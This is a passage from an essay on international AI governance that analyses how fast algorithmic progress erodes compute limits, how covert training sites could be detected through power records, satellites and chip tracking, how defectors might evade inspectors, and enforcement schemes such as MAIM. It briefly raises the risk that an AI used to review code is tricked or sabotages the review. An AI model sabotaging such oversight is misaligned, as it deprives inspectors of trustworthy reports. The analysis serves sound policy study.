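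Ho reviewed all of this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is now that the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating that gap to a full year gives an improvement of 5^12, or 240 million times. Ho also accepts that his own work may greatly overestimate the rate, since it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

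If the computing power needed falls tenfold each year (k = 10), the thousandfold margin gives a delay of 3 years. The ends of Ho's interval give delays of 10 years and less than 2 years.

Putting the highest of these figures into the formula is a problem, however, because Scher measured how quickly followers reach an ability that someone already has. He distinguishes this catching up from progress at the frontier, where nobody has the ability yet. Followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the computation. That 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT.

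If a ban works, nobody builds the dangerous system, so defectors have no such system to copy. They can distil the strongest existing models, but Ho notes that distillation doesn't take anyone beyond the level of the best teacher. The relevant k for a ban is therefore the frontier rate, which is probably lower than 20. It is also harder to measure, because it depends on how well old methods would have done with far more computation than anyone used.

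### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

Ho finds a rate of 10 times a year odd because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look fairly similar. They came out nearly six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient. It has some new components, but it is hard to see how they could account for a gain that large.

The earlier study by Ho's group implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made it only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers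 replaced. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and found most of the missing factor. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, their results give a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better division of computation between model size and data together account for 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms so that the separate gains add up.

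These results give two values of k. For models whose training runs grew along that trend, total progress was about 2.1-fold a year. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think progress over the whole decade may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

The lower figure does not apply to hidden projects, even though they are small. If it did, it would help defenders of monitoring. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger than one of 10^16 FLOP, and about 80 times larger than the runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain of 3,360. A defector with 320 chips would therefore get the full benefit of every large-scale improvement already found.

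The study does offer defenders a different explanation for the steady progress, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* sets out. If a new algorithm's advantage over an old one grows with computing power, and developers use more computing power every year, then the measured gain rises every year even if nobody invents anything else. Observers mistake one big invention for a stream of small ones. But the computing power needed for a *particular* ability falls only when somebody invents something, then stays the same until the next invention.

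This makes progress less steady than the formula assumes. The switch from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Another invention as good as that would cut a thousandfold margin to about threefold, and the coalition might not hear about it. There also might not be another for decades. A regime that planned for the average rate of progress would do badly if such an invention did come.

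There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the study. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates the trend across about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out most of the later stages of training and uses other people's estimates for the effect of better data. Ho suspects that most of the progress came from better data, such as text that developers carefully filter or generate with existing models. If he is right, k could stay high even without another architectural advance as large as the transformer.

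### How long before everyone has it?

The lag between the best models and those that anyone can download shows how fast ability spreads when no ban is in force. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers inside them, so others can run and modify the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For cyber-attack skills, which matter more for safety, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind in these skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

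These figures may be a little too short. *How far behind are open models* compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones, and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the secret ones. That would make sense if developers of open models train with the public tests in mind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lag of four to ten months seems about right.

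AI capabilities soon reach consumer hardware too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

However, these are lags in *running* models, and the companies that trained them had large data centres. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. So a lag of a few months doesn't mean that a defector in a warehouse could train such a model a few months after the leaders do. The evidence on training is less clear-cut. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch AI's combined index of ability, against 150 for GPT-5. By Epoch's figures, training Kimi K2.5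 took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Even that run was nearly six times larger than the hidden capacity in the example.

The formula no longer applies if anyone trains a dangerous model and its weights get out, because the coalition would then have to stop people from *running* it on hardware that millions own. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove to other states that every copy of a model is gone. The coalition therefore has to prevent the first dangerous training run, including one by its own members.

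### Five others within two years

Yudkowsky forecast in item 4 that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Nobody can test this directly yet, since as far as anyone knows no AI developer can destroy the world. But one can ask how long five other developers take to match whatever the leader can do.

GPT-5 is a convenient starting point because it was at or near the top, with a score of 150, when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Google passed that score in November 2025, Anthropic in February 2026, and Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba in April. Five other companies had therefore caught up within nine months, and a sixth, Z.ai, was less than a tenth of a point short. Alibaba barely passed, and each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact order means little. But the forecast allowed two years, and even if Alibaba actually caught up six months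 later, it would still be well within that period.

The field has stayed crowded since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. According to Globaia, the record on that index has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish.

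On this rough test, Yudkowsky was right about the number of followers but overestimated how long they would take to catch up. There are two reasons for caution. Matching a leader's benchmark scores with the help of distillation and published research is easier than matching an ability that the leader keeps secret. And a leader whose AI systems do much of its research might widen its lead just when the gap matters.

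For a monitoring regime, though, the number of *governments* with such developers matters more. All six of the companies that reached 150 by April 2026 are American or Chinese, so one agreement between two states could cover them all. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about anyone else, they guessed that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That is still a short time, but those developers are much weaker than the two states that would be trying to stop them, and they work in the open.

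### Could a ban on research slow the fall?

All the measured values of k come from a period when thousands of well-paid people were trying to raise it, with more computation every year and few legal limits. A ban would change these conditions. Lowering k from 3 to 1.3, which would extend the time from 6 years to 26, would require slowing research to about a quarter of its past pace, measured by the logarithm of k. If the true rate is nearer to Ho's 10, research would have to slow to about a ninth.

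Barnett thinks that governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That is easy to believe if they set the limit on training close to the danger point. With a fivefold margin and k = 20, the delay is about six months. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore forbid research that makes AI more capable or makes the ban harder to verify.

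Such a ban might work better than item 4 suggests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI algorithms much, and expects that making the work illegal would deter almost all of them. It compares this to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with DNA. It argues that those who continued despite a ban would progress more slowly without funding or respectable colleagues. This position is softer than the one in the list, which makes an exception only for a complete halt. The two are consistent, since slowing research only delays the deadline, but the website treats the delay as worthwhile.

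Secrecy would also help. Part of Yudkowsky's complaint in item 4 is that people publish their improvements, and a ban could stop publication even where it couldn't stop the research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods shared across the industry raised efficiency by 7.5 times over the period it covers, while individual developers differed by up to 61 times in the computation they needed for the same ability. In the most extreme case, a defector 61 times less efficient than the best developer would need nearly 4 extra years at k = 3, though it could try to hire that developer's staff or steal its methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that secrecy only slows followers, who still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops completely.

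If the most valuable inventions show their worth only at large scale, people who can't do large training runs will also have trouble finding them. Ho quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues also expect some ideas to look poor in small tests that would be excellent in large ones. They conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and models the growth of ability as proportional to the growth of computation, so halving the growth of computation halves the growth of ability.

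*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a good objection to this. Perhaps researchers found methods that work best at large scale *because* they expected ever more computation. If a law capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP, anyone still doing research would look for methods that work best at that scale, and might find many that had been overlooked. There is no good evidence either way, since nobody has tried frontier research under a permanent cap. Better data could also get around the problem, because much of the work of filtering text and writing practice tasks doesn't involve large training runs and would look to an inspector much like ordinary software work.

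I would guess, with little confidence, that a serious ban on research and large experiments could lower k from between 3 and 10 to between 1.3 and 2. The delay would then be 10 to 26 years if hidden capacity stayed constant.

AI systems that do research are the biggest threat to that guess. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI can take over their work, and that change has already begun. According to Epoch AI, people working on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. A defector can't easily hire a hundred of the world's best AI researchers unnoticed, but a ban on training new models leaves the existing ones in place, and a defector could use a downloaded model to work on the problem in the same warehouse as the chips. So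 the k that a ban can achieve depends on how good AI is at research when the ban begins.

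## What would a monitoring regime look for, and what can AI add?

The length of the delay also depends on hidden capacity, which depends on what inspectors may examine and how much evidence a hidden project leaves. The draft treaty that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025 is a useful test case. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls it the most restrictive proposal of its kind, so a project that could evade it could presumably evade the others too.

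### The terms of the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, show the training code and data to the coalition's technical staff, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to any further training of models that exist when the agreement begins.

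The ban deliberately starts at a low level because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues want a safety margin in case better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. The agreement would forbid even a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training run, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The coalition can enforce these limits only if it knows where the chips are. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent computing power, would have to keep them in a declared facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.) States would have 120 days to register all such clusters, and after that would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and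 the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features. Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips were doing, and any chips whose use they couldn't determine would have to stay off.

To find undeclared sites, the coalition would rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which a country has to open a suspected site within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Each needs the agreement of the whole executive council, whose members at first are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has challenge inspections that the accused state can't refuse, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has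 ever used them.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but they described three developments that would make it fail. Better algorithms could eventually make home computers dangerous, as in the earlier calculation. A new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips would have the same effect, perhaps with little warning. And if existing models became good enough to do AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ran on the chips as well as what they trained, which might be impossible. In August 2025 it wasn't obvious to them that any model was that good. By mid-2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

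### From FLOP to electricity

At the chip speed given earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP would keep 80 H100s busy for a year, and a run of 10^27 would keep 80,000 busy. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and adds 60% for cooling. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, a run that lasts one year needs roughly this much power:

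| Training run (FLOP) | H100s running for a year | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 130 kW | 110 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1.3 MW | 1,100 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 13 MW | 11,000 |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 130 MW | 110,000 |

A defector could use less power by training for longer, but someone who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake a run that is too slow. Parshall puts the longest sensible run at about two years if a treaty has slowed research, and at four and a half months at today's pace. Even over two years, a 10^27 FLOP run would draw about 64 megawatts, or half that with less precise arithmetic.

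Satellites can find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would need an array of tall cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the sort of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The paper cites an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

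A run of 10^27 FLOP at a single site is normally visible from space, while a run of 10^24 is not. But these results come from data centres that nobody was trying to hide. If a state were determined to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 20 homes, and they use it day and night, whereas most businesses close in the evening. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only 6 with a load that steady. Utilities have already caught hidden users of this size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 of these sites, drawing 20 to 40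 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power going into each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

A more careful defector would put the chips inside a business that already used a lot of power. Parshall assumes the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could hide a 16-chip cluster. Inspectors would have to visit these sites at random. A defector would need about 130 clusters to complete 10^26 FLOP in two years, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with fewer than 3,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and the same chance of finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year. That is still possible, since the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a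 year.

However, the MIRI agreement bans everything above 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size needs only two clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year in the United States alone. Random inspection works worst against the smallest conspiracies because they have the fewest sites inspectors could find. If the coalition sets its limit low to allow for better algorithms, it also has to find smaller projects.

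Parshall's figures also assume that the electricity records haven't been falsified and that the defector doesn't generate its own power. They therefore apply to a company hiding from its government, but much less to a government hiding its own project. In that case the thousands of domestic inspectors would work for the defector, and foreigners would have only their 20 challenge inspections.

Records of chip sales are another source of evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 80 chips. But if the coalition can track new chips, a defector can't easily replace the hidden ones as they wear out, so hidden capacity would shrink over time. This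 was the most favourable case in the earlier table of delays.

### What AI can add

Much of this detection doesn't require AI. BC Hydro's method uses addition and subtraction, and Parshall's test for a steady load divides a building's average demand by its peak. One of the better tools for monitoring declared data centres comes from sonar.

When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause about once a second to exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm, because requests come and go at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar technique to follow the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method needs only a power meter that the operator can't tamper with, placed on the supply cable and taking at least two readings a second. In simulations,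 it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which concealed up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, though, the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, a model trained with this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. If the computing requirement falls threefold a year, the extra computation would set a defector back by 7 to 14 months.

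These are good results for such a cheap device, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre with many chips. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. Inspectors can also only fit a meter to a cable they know about.

AI can add more where people would otherwise have to look at images or read documents. The tools for analysing satellite images already exist. Epoch AI maintains a public database of the largest AI data centres, which its staff compile from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Its *Google Omaha* entry, for example, estimates that one site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts. AI could do similar work for every industrial building in the world, every week. It still couldn't recognise a 100-chip site by its cooling towers, because a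 site that small has none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is running AI or something else.

AI could also follow up leads that nobody would bother with today. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres in news reports, social media and the records of companies that supply specialised components. Most oddities in such material will be innocent. Suppose, using invented figures, that one lead in 10,000 is real and that an analyst who costs $200 a day needs two days to check each one. Finding a real project then costs $4 million. If an AI could check each lead for $2, it would cost $20,000. The coalition could then investigate much weaker leads, such as a cold store that ordered a second transformer,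 which is the kind of lead a small hidden site would leave. This is still a proposal, and such an AI would be hard to train and test because few covert projects are known.

Secret code poses a different problem, because AI companies and armed forces will not let foreign inspectors read it. Scher proposes a real version of the machine imagined earlier, which reads everything but never leaves the building. An AI would screen all the code, experiment logs and research documents at organisations that might break the rules, and report only what bears on compliance. It might report that a program contains a new training method without revealing the method. Companies already use AI products to look for bugs in code, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of these tools to look for violations.

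Scher points out two difficulties. The inspectors have to make sure the review happens every time it should, on the right code. They also have to trust that nobody has tricked the AI and that it isn't sabotaging the review (a later section discusses this problem). A further weakness is that the AI can only review the code it is given, so it would miss forbidden work that an employee keeps on a private laptop at home.

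The same kind of review could help with permitted training. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors must confirm that each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP uses only approved methods, and an AI could read the code much faster than they could. The draft also provides for rerunning some declared work to check that the results match. This mostly requires trusted chips, although an AI could help choose which pieces to rerun.

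### Two covert sites among ten thousand

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if covert projects are rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100 chips. Suppose an AI examines 10,000 sites, 2 of which contain covert projects, and flags 95% of the covert sites and 1% of the innocent ones. On average it will flag 1.9 covert sites and about 100 innocent ones, so about 2% of its alarms will be real.

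The usual remedy is to check the flagged sites again by a different method. The table assumes that every check is as accurate as the first and independent of the others, and that inspectors drop a site as soon as it passes one check.

| Number of checks | Covert sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Chance that a covert site escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 100 | 2% | 5% |
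| 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 64% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.01 | 99% | 14% |

A second check cuts the number of sites to visit from a hundred to about three. The police of a cooperative country could easily visit a hundred sites, but if all of them were in one uncooperative country, the visits would use up five years' worth of challenge inspections. The drawback of adding a check is that a covert site can escape detection by passing either one.

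The 1% also has to cover a whole round of checking. A power meter with a 1% chance of a false alarm in every five-minute period would raise nearly three a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining a full day of readings, which allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Even at that rate, testing 10,000 sites every day would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year. That is tolerable at declared sites, where inspectors are already present and can check.

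A more serious problem is that the checks may not be independent. A cold-storage warehouse has large chillers and uses electricity steadily day and night, so it might set off both an image classifier and a power test. If half of the first check's false alarms also set off the second, 50 innocent sites remain instead of one, and the share of remaining alarms that are real falls from 64% to about 3.5%.

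A defector could take advantage of this by hiding its chips in a cold store. Inspectors who had already visited dozens of cold stores and found no chips might stop checking them. The defector could also pay for decoys, such as cryptocurrency mines, which use power in much the same way as a hidden cluster.

Other tricks would make both checks miss the site. If the defector obtained the coalition's AI model, or a similar one, it could adjust the site's appearance and power use until the model stopped flagging the site. If the coalition used one model for both checks, both might then miss it. A government could hide the site even more effectively by falsifying the electricity records and issuing building permits to match.

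The second check should therefore rely on evidence that the defector can't adjust together with the first. Foreign satellites are useful for this because they need no permission from the country below. Chip sales records kept abroad and human witnesses are useful too. Parshall estimates that 130 clusters would keep at least one or two technicians busy full-time, and electricians and internet providers might notice something odd as well. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI contributes little to this check and may even weaken it, because a project that uses AI in place of human researchers has fewer people who might talk.

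### What would get past it

A defector could make training harder to detect by spreading it over many small sites. Training normally happens in one place because the chips have to exchange results so often. With newer methods such as DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and shares its changes only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections could be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such methods keep improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

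Parshall's figures are more encouraging for the inspectors. The version of the MIRI agreement that Parshall uses also limits unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Every DiLoCo site has to hold the whole model in memory, so the limit forces the defector to train a smaller model, which takes far more computation to reach the same ability. A run equivalent to 10^27 FLOP would need nearly 34,000 clusters within the limit. A defector who added memory to the chips would need only about 1,300, but inspectors would probably find one of them with fewer than 300 random visits a year.

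The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider who does the inspecting. Parshall's inspectors can enter any of 235,000 American businesses, but they could not do the same if the clusters were spread across thirty countries, several of them outside the treaty. Smaller distributed runs are harder to catch anyway because they need fewer sites.

Scher reports a study by Peter Barnett which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, and the MIRI agreement would let anyone own 16 H100s without registering them. Researchers would still need larger clusters to find out which ideas work at scale, and those are easier to detect.

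For small experiments, the regime has to monitor people instead of chips. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. This is possible, though intrusive, because probably a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. That guess covers law-abiding people and their employers, but not the downloaded models that could do the research instead.

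**Stolen or published models.** A defector who already has a capable model can skip the large training run, which is the easiest part of an AI project to detect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, many of which anyone could download. The agreement lets people run these models but limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. The rule on chips does little to enforce that limit, because nobody has to register a set of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently with lower-precision arithmetic, could do 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that speed, they would reach 10^23 in 73 days. Someone who stole the weights of a stronger, unreleased model could use the same 16 chips to improve it.

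## Once a defector is found, who can stop it in time?

Finding a forbidden project is useful only if someone can stop it before it finishes, so every step of a monitoring regime, from noticing the project to shutting it down, has to fit within that time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe this condition for rival states that monitor each other. Each state has to detect and respond to dangerous AI development in less than the other's breakout time, which is how long the other would need to secretly exceed the permitted level.

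Suppose a defector starts a training run that will last six months, or about 182 days. The table compares three coalitions, using invented figures.

| Days spent | Human analysts | AI analysts | AI analysts, reluctant governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the project | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirming what it is | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Deciding what to do | 45 | 45 | 120 |
| Shutting it down | 14 | 14 | 14 |
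| Total | 149 | 76 | 151 |

All three would stop the six-month project, though the first and third would have only about a month to spare. If the run lasted three months (91 days), only the second would stop it, with 15 days left. In this example, AI shortens the response by 73 days, but reluctance among governments then adds 75. If governments need more than 91 days to decide, better detection can't help them stop a three-month project.

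AI mostly shortens the first two rows. It might shorten the fourth a little, for instance by finding weaknesses in the defector's computer network, but it would not make police or aircraft move faster. The third row is political. An AI can set out the evidence clearly, but a president who has to order a raid on a foreign building will want to know why the AI suspects that building.

The defector also chooses how long the project lasts. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes six months on 160 H100s, or three months on 320. The extra chips would cost about $5 million and draw another 256 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to detect. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 160,000 chips for six months or 320,000 for three, and a defector would struggle to hide either number. So a very short secret project is mainly a danger once small runs have become dangerous.

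Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. Challenge inspections could take much longer to begin, because the rules set no deadline for the United States and China to approve them.

A member needs its rival's consent to inspect a suspected data centre, but not to attack it. Any member with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Members are supposed to try sanctions first unless time is short. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling. A member that doesn't wait may save weeks, but it acts before anyone has inspected the data centre.

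### The AI immune system

Another way to save time is to make the decision in advance. Andrew Critch described an example in 2022, which he called an "AI immune system". In it, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch wanted to illustrate how the work of making a large change could be divided among many states and companies. He set aside whether this change would be enough, and said the proposal needed much more detail.

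The system could enforce the rules extremely fast because the devices would already be in place, with permission to fire. Deciding and acting might take seconds instead of weeks, but mistakes would happen just as quickly. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, one check by an AI flagged about 100 innocent sites along with the two covert ones. Devices that fired at every flagged site would burn out all of them, and perhaps nearby buildings such as hospitals. The devices also respond to AI agents that are already running, so they might do nothing about a training run in a shielded basement until it was over.

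Yudkowsky replied by asking whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it. He asked who the global dictatorship running the pulse emitters was, how it monitored every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked whether the plan included AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and who would control the drones. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He argued that a plan sounds less frightening when its author leaves the steps vague, and that nobody can tell whether Critch's plan is milder until Critch makes it more specific.

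Critch imagined people installing the emitters in various jurisdictions. The most damaging question is what happens if a country refuses. Developers of forbidden AI can move there, so the coalition must either force that country to comply or accept a gap in the system. Even if many institutions share the work, the plan needs an answer to this because it has to cover the whole world.

But an act can be drastic because it is violent or because it requires a very capable AI. An airstrike on a data centre is violent, but air forces can carry one out without any AI. So even if Yudkowsky is right that effective enforcement would be as frightening as burning all GPUs, it may not need an AI too capable to be safe. In a 2023 *TIME* article, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Yudkowsky himself called for an international moratorium whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter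 by airstrike".

Enforcement can also be less violent than burning all GPUs. It destroys only the defectors' property rather than everyone's, and destroys nothing if the threat is enough to stop them. But if enforcement led to a nuclear war over one data centre, that would be far worse than the loss of every GPU on Earth.

A plan for enforcement can be specific. The draft by Scher and colleagues answers most of Yudkowsky's questions, though some of the answers are frightening. It lists the kinds of force that members may use, forbids annexation and regime change, and requires a public statement of what would end an attack. Scher and colleagues say they are explicit because the threat works only if everyone understands it.

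### Karnofsky's last resort

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a more gradual approach in 2022. He imagined a cautious AI company that expects to have very powerful AI within a year, and has six months to two years before anyone else can deploy something similar. He also imagined an international agency that tracks AI projects and tries to shut down dangerous ones. Both start with mild measures, such as sharing safety research selectively and making deals with other developers. Later they deploy safe AI systems widely, so that cautious developers stay ahead.

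If none of this is enough, the agency asks governments to suppress dangerous AI around the world by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. Karnofsky notes that governments have suppressed dangerous technologies before, such as chemical weapons and ozone-damaging gases. He also considers ways to speed up the decision. For example, the US Congress could authorise the president in advance to act on the agency's recommendations. He wants the agency to build strong relationships with governments early, because a government that hears the warning for the first time might decide to deploy the most advanced AI before its rivals do.

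The agency would have no army. It would rely mainly on its reputation for good advice, which might be enough to get the police to close a data centre in a friendly country. If the defector had nuclear weapons, the agency would have to persuade other governments to risk a nuclear war. If the defector were one of the powers the agency relied on for support, that power could ignore the advice and discourage its allies from following it.

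Karnofsky also suggests that advanced AI could develop surveillance tools and weapons to help governments carry out the suppression. He hopes these systems would very probably be safe. But he can imagine the company and the agency arguing for taking a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned AI, if the alternative is to stand by while someone else deploys a worse one. He calls this a true last resort, and warns that people are biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. An AI that could design weapons to overcome a nuclear power would not be passively safe, so at this point Karnofsky's plan needs the kind of AI that Yudkowsky says any pivotal act needs.

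### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no nuclear-armed great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, since it would fear either domination by the rival or an AI that nobody controlled. Such a power would threaten to sabotage the project, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and eventually with missiles. If every power expects this, none of them will race to build a superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

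Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is practical today. Data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation and MAIM relies on striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this matters. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of disarming its enemy. Success is worth V, failure brings damage D, and the attack costs I either way. The strike breaks even when

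V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

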